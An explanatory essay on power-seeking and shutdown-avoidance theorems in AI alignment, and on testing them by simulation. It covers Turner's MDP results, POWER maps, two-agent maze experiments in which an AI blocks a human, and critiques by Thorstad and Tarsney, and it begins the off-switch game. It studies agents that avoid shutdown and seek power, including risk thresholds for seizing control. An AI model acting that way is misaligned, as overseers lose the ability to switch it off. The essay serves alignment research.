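# Testing formal AI alignment results by simulation with relaxed assumptions

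## Formal results, their idealizations and three ways to relax them

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their designers and users want. Much of this work is experimental, but some is mathematical. In the mathematical work, researchers describe a simplified agent in a simplified world, state their assumptions about both, and prove that such an agent will behave in a certain way, such as resisting shutdown or keeping its goals even when it can rewrite its own code. A formal alignment result consists of the model of the agent and its world, the assumptions, and the conclusion that follows from them.

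The assumptions usually describe an agent that nobody could build, because it never errs and knows exactly how its world works. Anyone applying the conclusion to a real system therefore has to ask what happens when the assumptions are somewhat wrong. Checking the proof more carefully does not answer that question. Proof assistants such as Lean, which verify each step of a mathematical argument, can certify that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. But as *VALG* (2026), a paper on an automated system for machine-learning theory, points out, the AI provers that work with them generally take the formal statement as fixed and do not check whether it still answers the original research question. Formalization does help expose assumptions. *VALG* describes a project, AI4SLT, in which encoding standard learning theory in Lean revealed implicit assumptions and skipped steps in the usual presentations.

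Relaxing a theorem means replacing one of its assumptions with a weaker or more realistic one and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Sometimes a second proof can settle this. When the proof is too hard, or when the size of an effect matters more than its existence, a researcher can run a simulation by writing the model as a program that violates the assumption, running it a few thousand times and counting the outcomes.

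Philosophers of science call the general idea robustness analysis, and it is older than AI alignment. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen review the debate about it in a chapter for *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Scientific Modeling*. Its defenders, following Richard Levins and William Wimsatt, hold that a conclusion deserves some trust if it survives many changes of model. Critics object that the models are seldom independent of one another, so their agreement may be weak evidence. The objection applies here too, because two small simulated worlds by the same programmer share most of their assumptions.

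### Agents, rewards and optimal choice

Most of the theorems use a Markov decision process (MDP) as their model. An agent moves through a set of states by taking actions. Transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each state after an action, and each state has a numerical reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The standard toy example is a gridworld, where the states are the cells of a grid and the actions are steps between them.

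Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward ten steps away is worth about 0.35. An optimal policy maximizes expected total discounted reward. As γ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as immediate ones and the total grows without limit, so theorists compare average reward per step instead.

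An agent must go left or right. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent stays for good. The right path leads to a second fork, with a different end state on each branch. Each end state gives its own fixed reward at every step the agent spends there, and nothing else gives any reward. This environment is a simplified version of one that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses to introduce its theorems.

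Suppose the left end state gives a reward of 0.6 per step, the two on the right give 0.3 and 0.8, and γ is 0.9. Value iteration, a standard way to find the optimal policy, starts with a value of zero for every state. It then sweeps through the states repeatedly, setting each state's value to its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state under the best available action. The end state with reward 0.8 leads only to itself, so its value rises from 0.8 to 1.52 to 2.17 and so on toward 8. The other two end states settle at 6 and 3. The second fork is therefore worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Going right from the start is worth 0.9 × 7.2 = 6.48, compared with 4.86 for going left, so the optimal policy goes right and then to the end state with reward 0.8.

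Value iteration needs every transition probability and every reward as input. A real agent rarely has either.

### The result under its own conditions

Nobody knows what reward function a future agent will have, so theorists often draw one at random. Let the three rewards be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Each end state then has a 1/3 chance of having the highest reward. Two of the three are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 2/3.

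Any distribution that treats the three end states alike and never produces ties gives 2/3, not just the uniform one, because the result comes from the symmetry between the states. Similar counting arguments, on a larger scale, underlie the power-seeking theorems, under which most reward functions favor keeping options open.

A programmer could confirm the number by drawing 10,000 sets of rewards, running value iteration on each and counting how often the policy goes right. The fraction would usually be within a percentage point of 2/3. This simulation only illustrates the theorem, because the program satisfies the theorem's conditions, and a result far from 2/3 would point to a bug.

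Illustrations are still useful for showing details of an effect that a general proof leaves vague. In 2022 Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI published gridworld maps of POWER, the average optimal future value available from a state. The computations used value iteration to find optimal policies for rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. On a 3-by-3 grid, POWER is higher in the center than in the corners. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has roughly equal POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle. Harris later studied pairs of agents, and calls the results as a whole "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals. That is too strong as a claim about real systems, because the computations concern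 optimal agents with randomly drawn goals, which the theory had already assumed.

### The usual idealizations

Exact optimality is the most common idealization. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks are only partly observable, though they expect their main conclusions to generalize.

The results also idealize the environment, which has to be well-behaved and which the agent is often assumed to know completely. *General agents contain world models* (2025), for example, assumes an environment that is finite, stationary (its rules never change) and communicating (the agent can get from any state to any other). The left-right environment fails the last condition because nothing leads out of an end state, and any environment with a permanent off switch fails it too.

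Some results include a person, usually one assumed to be rational. The first theorem in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) concerns a user, Alice, who consults AI models before she acts, and it assumes that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to her exact best action. The paper then relaxes this assumption by proving a second version in which Alice follows "quantal response", meaning she picks better options more often but not always. She still does nearly as well as possible, with a loss that depends on how noisy her choices are and on errors in alignment and estimation. However, the new proof adds the assumptions that Alice reports her beliefs honestly and that the information available to her satisfies a further technical condition.

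The 2/3 above assumes a symmetric reward distribution. The assumption of unlimited training is easier to overlook, because often only the word "converges" implies it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which sets out links between game theory and reinforcement learning (training an agent by reward), has a table that grades the guarantee behind each learning method. Some methods have a theorem under stated conditions, others have only a statement about the limit of training or the average over it, and the rest are heuristics with no guarantee of convergence. A guarantee about the limit gives no assurance about an agent that has had a finite amount of training.

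Authors sometimes list their idealizations. In the 2020 blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, Alexander Turner listed six simplifying assumptions of the early theorems and marked three as relaxed, all by proof: infinite far-sightedness, a deterministic environment and the Markov property. The theorems still assumed independent and identically distributed rewards, optimality, and a finite, fully observable environment. Turner had also sketched proofs for other reward distributions but withdrew them because the correct theorems seemed to take a different form.

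*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) lists ten idealizations and separates technical choices, such as the exact model of an agent's errors, from foundational assumptions, such as a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. In a simulation, changing the error model takes a line or two of code. Removing the clean boundary is much harder, because an ordinary simulation has one part that chooses actions and another that computes what happens next.

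### Replacing the agent

The first way to relax a theorem is to keep the environment and the rewards but replace the optimal agent with a worse one. Suppose the agent makes its first move at random 30% of the time and otherwise chooses optimally. It now goes right with probability 0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/2, or about 62%. In general, if the first move is random a fraction p of the time, the probability of going right is 2/3 − p/6. Right remains the more likely move for any p below 1. Algebra is enough to show this in such a small case, so no simulation is needed.

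An optimal agent collects 0.75 per step on average, the expected maximum of three uniform draws. The noisy agent's mistakes reduce its average to 0.70, a regret of 0.05 per step.

Other kinds of mistake change how often the agent goes right. A Boltzmann-rational agent, the most common form of quantal response, goes right with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/T)), where Δ is the per-step reward of the best end state on the right minus that of the best one on the left, and T is a temperature that sets the noise. Such an agent goes right about 65% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and about 54% at a temperature of 1. At the lower temperature it errs mainly when the two rewards are close, whereas the agent with random first moves errs just as often when they are far apart. The description "a somewhat irrational agent" is therefore too vague to specify a simulation, and two simulations that both test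 such an agent can disagree without either being wrong.

Ignorance of the available options can weaken the effect more than noise can. If the agent has discovered only one of the two end states on the right, it knows of one option on each side and goes right half the time, so the effect disappears. Turner and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, an environment with 10^(10^10) actions. On one side, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. The other side has three end states, but two of them can each be reached by only a single action. An optimal agent has more options on the side with three. An agent that learns by trying actions at random will practically never find those two, so in practice it has more to choose from on the side with two.

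Tětek and colleagues distinguish four ways for an agent to fall short: it may choose suboptimal actions, have a slightly wrong utility function, have wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future at the wrong rate. They prove worst-case results for all four, with a fixed bound on the size of each error. A simulation with randomly drawn errors would instead estimate the average case, and they list this kind of probabilistic analysis as future work. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli also relied on proof when they replaced the agent with decision rules ranging from optimal to random to learned.

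### Changing the reward distribution

If the agent is optimal again but the left end state's reward is raised by 0.5, as a designer might do if left stood for safe behavior, going right is optimal in only 5/24 of cases, about 21%. The best end state on the right must now exceed the left one's original reward by more than 0.5. A bonus above roughly 0.17 is enough to make going right optimal in less than half of cases.

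So the 2/3 result holds under a lot of noise in the agent but only very little favoritism in the rewards. This difference is the example's most useful lesson, and someone who tested only one of the two relaxations could easily miss it.

Choosing at random which end state gets the bonus restores the original number. If all three are equally likely to get it, going right is optimal 21% of the time when the left state gets it and about 90% of the time when either of the others does, so the average is again 2/3. Later versions of the power-seeking theorems take a similar approach. They allow any reward distribution, but their conclusion is about most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

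Researchers dispute whether shuffled rewards are relevant to a real agent. Turner and colleagues concede that AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so an arbitrary one is a poor guide to what designers will write down. They add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that an agent acts on its own values, so shuffled versions of them matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with them. He objects that the model has no account of how an agent acquires values in training. This seems right, but it leaves open whether training reliably puts the bonus on the left, and answering that requires evidence about training.

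### Randomizing the environment

The third option is to draw the environment at random. Researchers often use random MDPs, whose transition probabilities come from a chosen distribution. In the left-right example, the natural quantity to vary is the number of end states on each side. If there are m end states on the left and n on the right, and their rewards are independent and identically distributed, going right is optimal with probability n/(m + n).

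| End states on the left | 1 on the right | 2 on the right | 3 on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2/5 | 1/2 |

If both numbers come from the same distribution, here 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance, the average over the table is exactly 1/2, so neither side is favored overall. But in the environments where the numbers differ, the side with more end states still wins about 67% of the time. Which side that is varies between environments, so an experimenter who reported only the overall average would wrongly conclude that the effect had vanished.

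The average also depends on the sampling distribution, which the experimenter picks. If the left side has 1 or 2 end states and the right side has 2 or 3, right is optimal in about 63% of cases. The change from 50% to 63% comes from the experimenter's choice, not from any fact about the world. A worst-case claim depends less on the distribution, because a single permitted environment in which it fails is enough to refute it. For example, "right is always more likely to be optimal" is false if the table includes a row with more end states on the left than on the right.

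Even the number of end states is partly a modeling choice. Thorstad imagines replacing an agent's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. Counting end states would then predict that most agents head for Dreamland. For example, the left end state could stand for shutdown and be split into eight. The probability that going right is optimal then drops from 2/3 to 2/10 if the eight states have independent rewards, but stays at 2/3 if they are the same outcome under different names and share one reward.

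Thorstad argues that either relabeling the states removes the danger, or a sensible agent ignores the relabeling, in which case the number of states was never a good guide to its behavior. A defender of the theorem would probably accept the second option and reply that we should count only outcomes that really differ. That is reasonable, but someone must then decide which outcomes differ, and a simulation cannot settle that because its programmer specified the states.

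### Checking the assumption itself

All three relaxations show what would happen if an assumption failed in a specified way, for example if the agent slipped 30% of the time or the designers favored the left by half a point. They don't show how often a real agent slips. Finding that out requires an assumption check, in which a researcher measures whether the theorem's condition holds in a real system.

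In the left-right case, a check could mean training a hundred agents and recording how often each one picks the end state with the highest reward, or collecting the reward functions that developers use and looking at where the high rewards fall. Checks and relaxations are useful together, because a measured error rate of 30% is hard to interpret without the calculation that turns it into 62%, and that calculation is of little use until someone has measured a rate close to 30%.

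Illustrations and relaxations are easy to confuse. Suppose a paper trains a neural network in a gridworld and finds that it behaves as a theorem predicts. If the network has become effectively optimal, the experiment only illustrates the theorem. If the network is measurably short of optimal, the experiment relaxes the assumption of optimality, and the paper should report the shortfall alongside the behavior. Neither experiment tests the large language models that people use, whose training differs from the gridworld network's in nearly every respect.

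Some assumptions fail in ways that changing a model's parameters would not reveal. In May 2023 Turner added a note to a 2019 post about the power-seeking theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objected that the post treats a reward function as the goal an agent pursues. He had come to think of reward as a signal that shapes a network during training and may leave it with some other goal or none. The left-right calculations all make the same assumption as the post. Even with the noisy agent, the half-point bonus or the random numbers of end states, the agent still chooses, well or badly, by the rewards it was given.

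## Power-seeking theorems with other agents and environments

In the left-right example, going right is optimal more often because any rewards that make the left end state best can be changed to favor going right by swapping that state's reward with the reward of an end state on the right. Turner and colleagues used this swap to prove theorems about finite MDPs and concluded that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Later researchers replaced the optimal agent with other decision rules, replaced arbitrary goals with goals that fit an agent's training, and computed power in mazes too large to work out by hand.

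### What the theorems count

Turner and colleagues represent an agent's options as visit distributions. A policy's visit distribution is the expected discounted number of steps the agent spends in each state. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that starts in an end state and stays there makes 10 discounted visits to that state and none to any other. A policy's value is the sum, over all states, of visits times reward, so the set of visit distributions available from a state determines the values the agent could achieve from there.

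One state offers at least as many options as another if its set of options contains a copy of the other's. A copy exists if swapping some states in pairs, and leaving the rest fixed, turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger one. The paper's main example has two rooms with two states each. The agent can stay indefinitely in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room, and it has to leave the other after a single step. Swapping the left states with the right ones shows that every option on the left has a counterpart on the right, but not the reverse.

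The word "most" has a technical meaning here. Permuting a reward function means keeping the same list of rewards and changing which state gets which. All the permutations of a function together form its orbit. Option A beats option B for most reward functions if, for every reward function R,

(number of functions in R's orbit that favor A) ≥ (number of functions in R's orbit that favor B).

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", because ties count for neither side and an even split satisfies the inequality. Turner and colleagues therefore add a second clause, which says that if A includes an extra option that could be uniquely best, the reverse inequality fails, so in at least one orbit more members favor A than oppose it. Every permutation counts equally, although they acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

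The definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The claim about "most" then becomes a comparison of probabilities, such as 2/3 against 1/3.

The proof uses the swap to pair each reward function that favors the smaller set of options with one that favors the larger set. The swap never sends two functions to the same one, so in every orbit at least as many functions favor the larger set as favor the smaller.

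The first theorem holds at every discount factor but requires an exact copy of a whole set of options, which few environments provide. The second applies to more environments, but it is about agents that maximize average reward per step, so only their long-run behavior matters. If such an agent can reach at least three states where it could stay forever, then for any one of those states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through that state on its way, but it cannot leave shutdown, so in that case ending up elsewhere means never shutting down. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

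Both theorems depend on exact symmetry, and Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness in the environment can destroy it. A random MDP is the extreme case. If its transition probabilities are drawn from a continuous distribution, one set of options will practically never contain an exact copy of another, so the theorems do not apply. Turner and colleagues leave "almost similar" sets to future work. A simulation could measure how quickly the tendency to seek power fades as the symmetry breaks.

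### POWER and detours

POWER measures how well placed an agent is to achieve whatever goal it turns out to have:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest expected total discounted reward from state s, R(s) is the reward in s, and E averages over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets just for being in s. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

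If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an end state has a POWER of 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state from which the agent can move to either of two end states has a POWER of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws. In the left-hand room, the agent can stay in one state but can occupy the other only every second step. The first state's POWER therefore falls between these values, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

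Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents need not head for states with high POWER. The following environment reproduces the numbers in their counterexample. An agent can go to A or to B. From A it can stay or move to B, and from B it can stay or move to C, where it remains. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of A approaches 3/4, because an agent at A can end up in any of the three states, and the POWER of B approaches 2/3. But going to A is optimal only if A has the highest reward, which happens 1/3 of the time. Otherwise, going through A delays the agent by a step.

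POWER averages the value an agent can achieve across reward functions, whereas the probability that a move is optimal is the share of reward functions for which it is best, however small the margin. The extra option at A raises POWER because it is valuable under a minority of reward functions. The two measures agree at a fork, where each move leads to a separate set of resting places and one set contains a copy of the other. Using a map of POWER to predict where agents will go assumes such a fork.

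### Agents that do not maximize

To find out how much of this depends on optimal choice, Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with retargetability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. A decision rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some swap turns every goal for which the rule favors the first set into a goal for which it favors the second. A rule that picks the same outcome for every goal is not retargetable.

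Their example is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table gives the probability that the agent survives, meaning it ends with one of the two fruits. Each of the first three rows covers two assignments, since swapping the fruits' utilities doesn't change this probability. The satisficing agent picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3.

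| Utility of death | Maximizes utility | Minimizes utility | Boltzmann-rational, temperature 1 | Satisfices, threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

For the first three rules, four of the six assignments favor survival and two favor death. The paper's caption gives the same two-thirds for the satisficing agent, but the entries show that only two assignments favor survival and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds, because ties do not count and no assignment favors death.

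Turner and Tadepalli prove the general result for these four rules and three more: choosing at random among tied optimal outcomes, taking the best of k random draws, and quantilizing (choosing at random from the top fraction of outcomes). They also prove it for any other rule that depends only on expected utilities. If the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one, at least n times as many permutations favor the larger set as favor the smaller. This confirms a conjecture from the 2021 paper that if one set has 500 times as many options as another, at least 500 times as many reward functions favor it.

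The bottom row of the table shows why the result is so general. When a rule depends only on utilities, each outcome gets the same total probability over the six assignments, so any two of the three outcomes together get two-thirds of the total. The same is true of an agent that ignores its utilities and chooses uniformly at random. The objection that real agents are not optimal therefore doesn't undermine the theorem. But a tendency shared by maximizers, minimizers and random agents comes from how the outcomes divide into sets, and it is poor evidence that capable agents in particular will value power.

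Noise can make the tendency to survive more uniform across the six assignments. A Boltzmann-rational agent with a temperature above about 10.4 is more likely to survive than to die under all of them, including the two in which death is worth the most. At a temperature of 20, its chance of survival ranges from 58% to 75%, and the mean is still 2/3.

The noise described so far affects only the choice of a final outcome, and it leaves the tendency to survive intact. Real agents also make errors in individual moves, which can reverse that tendency. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the difference in a footnote that contrasts driving to a random destination with turning the steering wheel at random. Suppose that reaching either fruit takes ten moves and that each move has a 10% chance of a fatal error. An agent that aims for a fruit then survives only 35% of the time. A maximizer aims for a fruit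 under two-thirds of the assignments, so it survives in about 23% of cases overall.

Turner and Tadepalli do consider learning. They prove that the learned choice is retargetable in a bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly tries actions and learns the reward for each. They also argue semi-formally about whether an agent leaves the first room of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to get out, so rewarding it for items elsewhere could not make it leave. Go-Explore, from 2021, explored well enough to reach many rooms, and they infer that changing the rewards could redirect it. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable and hence show stronger power-seeking tendencies. This hypothesis is plausible, but they ran no agents to test it.

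### Goals that fit the training data

An arbitrary permutation of a reward function might describe a goal that no training process would produce. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the training-compatible goal set, which contains all reward functions under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. The agent learns one of these goals, chosen at random.

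Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which agents learned to reach a coin at the end of each level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit the training equally well. When researchers moved the coin in a 2022 experiment, an agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin.

In the theorem, the trained agent reaches a new state where it can either shut down or continue. The shutdown state and all other states reachable from the new state are absent from the training data. Permuting the rewards of these unvisited states therefore doesn't change how well a goal fits the training, so every permutation of a compatible goal is also compatible. If shutdown is optimal under some goal, swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting makes shutdown suboptimal when the discount factor is high enough. If the agent can keep revisiting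 any of n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown.

That bound can be very loose because Krakovna and Kramar let the agent collect the shutdown state's reward only once, while it can collect another state's reward on every visit. At a discount factor of 0.9, a state the agent can enter at once and never leave yields a discounted total of ten times its reward. If there is one such state and rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal in only 5% of cases, although the bound would allow 50%. With two such states, shutdown is optimal in 0.3% of cases, and the bound would allow 33%. In the model of Turner and colleagues, a terminal state yields its reward forever, so the chances of shutdown would be exactly 1/2 and 1/3. An experimenter who used one convention to test a theorem built on the other could get the size of the effect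 wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Like Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar relaxed their assumption by proof and trained no agents. They list the remaining conditions: the agent learns a goal, training selects that goal at random from those that fit the training data, the environment is finite, rewards are nonnegative, the discount factor is high, and no training state is reachable from the new state. The second condition seems the most doubtful, because the proof gives equal weight to goals that fit the same data, even though one can be far simpler for a network to learn than another.

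### One agent in a maze

Harris's maps of POWER assume optimal policies and uniform rewards. They cover the 3-by-3 grid, the 7-by-7 maze with 31 open cells, and an irregular grid of 220 cells. They also vary the planning horizon, with discount factors from 0.01 to 0.99.

In the maze, an agent with a discount factor of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and the least at dead ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, POWER shifted toward the middle, as it also did on the 220-cell grid.

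In the short-sighted maps, where γ is close to 0, POWER is approximately the expected reward of the best cell the agent can occupy next, which is k/(k + 1) for k choices. POWER is therefore about 0.67 at a dead end (two choices, counting staying put), 0.75 in a corridor (three) and 0.80 at a three-way junction (four).

The far-sighted maps make small differences in POWER look large, because the colors in each map run from its own lowest value to its own highest. Turner and colleagues prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. At γ = 0.99, that is at most 0.01 between neighboring cells. Every cell in the maze is within seven steps of a central junction, so no cell's POWER can differ from the junction's by more than 0.07.

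Agents also don't gather where POWER is highest. An optimal agent already knows its goal, so it has no need to wait at the central junction, which is a good place to be when the goal is unknown. If it cares about the distant future, it goes to the cell with the highest reward and stays there. Since rewards are independent and identically distributed, each of the 31 cells is equally likely to be that cell, so as γ approaches 1, an optimal agent settles in any given dead end as often as at the central junction.

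### Two agents in a maze

Harris and simonsdsuo (a forum username) added a second agent to the maze in *Instrumental convergence* (2022). One agent, H, stands for a human and the other, A, for a powerful AI. H first learns an optimal policy for each of its reward functions while A moves at random. The program then freezes H's policy, and A learns the best response to it. This models an AI that learns so much faster than people that their policies seem fixed.

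The program computes both agents' POWER for every pair of positions, and the main result is the correlation between the two. A negative correlation means that positions where one agent has more POWER tend to be ones where the other has less. Harris and simonsdsuo call this instrumental misalignment.

Harris had first tried the method on the 3-by-3 grid, which has 81 pairs of positions. When the agents always had identical rewards, their POWER was also identical. H's POWER was slightly higher with H in a corner and A in the center (0.921) than with the positions swapped (0.914), because A could use its greater freedom of movement to benefit both. When the two reward functions were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER fell to about −0.5. In mixtures of the two cases, the correlation in POWER reached zero when the rewards had a correlation of about 0.2, though this threshold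 depends on the method of mixing.

In the maze, Harris and simonsdsuo kept the rewards independent and added a rule that the agents could not share a cell. The rule reduced the number of position pairs from 961 to 930. It had opposite effects on short-sighted and far-sighted agents.

| Discount factor | Correlation when agents can share a cell | Correlation when they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
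| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents get in each other's way when they are side by side, so both lose POWER there and share an interest in keeping apart. With A in the corridor cell next to H, H's POWER was 0.680 without the rule and 0.640 with it. With A at a junction farther away, it fell only from 0.653 to 0.651. Far-sighted agents have more reason to compete. A's POWER is highest when H is inside the dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze and A is close enough to block the exit. This advantage appeared fairly abruptly as the discount factor rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters.

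The blocking result is the most informative part of the work, because nobody programmed A to trap H. The negative correlations without the rule are less impressive, because they result largely from how the program assigns rewards. It draws a separate reward for every pair of positions, so H faces a new set of rewards whenever A moves. The agents' goals are statistically independent, but each agent's reward still depends heavily on the other's position.

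Suppose instead that each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and that the agents could share cells. Neither would then affect the other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, and the correlation over all 961 pairs would be exactly zero. Independent goals therefore produce conflict in this model when the goals concern the other agent, or when the agents compete for space. Harris and simonsdsuo suggest trying sparser and more uneven rewards, but rewards that ignore the other agent would be a more revealing test.

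The paper describes its conclusions as based on anecdotal examples from a small handful of the hundreds of experiments run. The four correlations come from a single maze, and a layout without a convenient dead end might give a different pattern.

None of these runs relaxes optimality. The single agent always has an exactly optimal policy, and so does A, given what H does. H's policy is optimal for a world in which A moves at random, but A no longer moves at random when the program measures POWER. H is therefore always mistaken about its environment in the same way. The experiments vary the layout, the rules of movement, the horizon and the relation between the agents' goals, but not the size of H's mistake.

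To test the optimality assumption, researchers could draw several hundred reward functions, train an agent on each, stop the training at different points, and record the agent's regret and how often it chose the move that kept more options open. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the tendency to keep options open appears after a finite amount of training, and mention value iteration as a case where it should. Neither they, Krakovna and Kramar, nor Harris and simonsdsuo ran such a test.

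### Do the theorems bear on real agents?

Thorstad's most basic objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, which fall far short of that. Most people would like more money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. POWER also measures how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and those goals might be harmless ones such as saving the whales.

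The objection is right about what the theorems prove. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that keep their options open will also take resources from others, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their best reply is that shutdown avoidance matters even if an agent has no ambition to rule. Developers rely on being able to switch off a system that misbehaves, and an agent with a moderately bad goal removes that safeguard if it resists being switched off.

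Thorstad also illustrates his objection to shuffled rewards with an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, both states of the left room at 2, both states of the right room at 1, and the remaining three states at 0. This agent will shut down. If it maximizes average reward, shutdown is strictly best under only about 19% of the permutations of these values. But the agent has only one set of values, and Thorstad compares it to a person who helps an old lady across the street and would never consider robbing her. Listing more crimes the person could commit adds permutations that favor crime without making the person any more likely to commit one.

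Krakovna and Kramar give the best answer to Thorstad. The helper in his example has met many old ladies, or at least many other people, and has learned how to treat them. The agent in their theorem has never encountered the states that matter, so its training record fits the permuted goals as well as the goal its designers wanted. Thorstad could reply that capable learners generalize from related experience, so training does favor some of the goals compatible with that record over others. The disagreement is about how a particular training process determines the values an agent assigns to situations that training never covered.

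In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea in response to a 2024 version of Thorstad's paper and related work by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Tarsney replaces the MDP and its discounted rewards with finite decision trees that end in outcomes. An agent's position determines which lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can bring about. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no possible utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney then compares four senses in which one position can give more power than another.

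| The more powerful position | How a random agent chooses |
|---|---|
| offers every lottery the other does, and more | more likely to choose it |
| has all the other's lotteries strictly inside its own set | almost certain to choose it |
| offers a relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | at least as likely to choose it |
| has a relabeled copy strictly inside its own set | more likely to choose it |

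The first two senses avoid one of Thorstad's objections. They compare the outcomes an agent can bring about, without relabeling any, so splitting shutdown into a vast harmless Dreamland cannot reverse the ranking. But they seldom apply, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. The last two senses apply more often, but they again assume that outcomes are interchangeable.

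Gallow objects that if power means the ability to get what you want, it is trivial that power is useful. Tarsney replies that the results also show that agents will sometimes give things up or take risks to get power. For example, suppose an agent's status quo is worth 0.5, and it could try to gain complete control and bring about an outcome worth 0.9. If failure is worth 0, the agent should accept up to a 44% risk of failing. If the status quo is worth 0.85, it should accept no more than about 6%. Tarsney concludes that power-seeking is most predictable in agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, unless they are already doing well or the attempt would mean sacrificing too much. In a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for such control, power-seeking is much less predictable.

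Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of every kind of random agent. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that assigns utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 0.92. An agent that assigns utility 1 to one outcome and 0 to all the others prefers the second, where its expected utility is 0.25 instead of 0.11.

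He leaves the probabilities for particular distributions to future research, but this case can be solved exactly. If the ten utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent chooses the second position about 89% of the time. A researcher who simulated only uniform rewards would find this strong preference and might report it as a fact about power, when a different distribution could reverse it. Harris's maps and the two-agent correlations all use uniform rewards, so their results might also depend on that choice.

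Even a reliable tendency to seek power does not necessarily threaten anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings and would each defer to anyone who asked for something else. Each friend has absolute power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not argue that real AI systems will have random goals, or goals that conflict with ours, and is unsure how hard it will be to prevent this.

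## The off-switch game with humans who make mistakes

The agents in the power-seeking theorems know their own goals exactly. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied a robot whose only goal is to serve a particular human, but which is unsure what that human wants. They proved that the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone, as long as the human is good enough at deciding when to press it. Later researchers relaxed almost every assumption behind this result, mostly with proofs and in a few cases with simulations.

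### Why an uncertain robot defers

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can defer, which means it proposes the action and waits for the human to allow it (U) or press the switch (0). Both players receive the same payoff.

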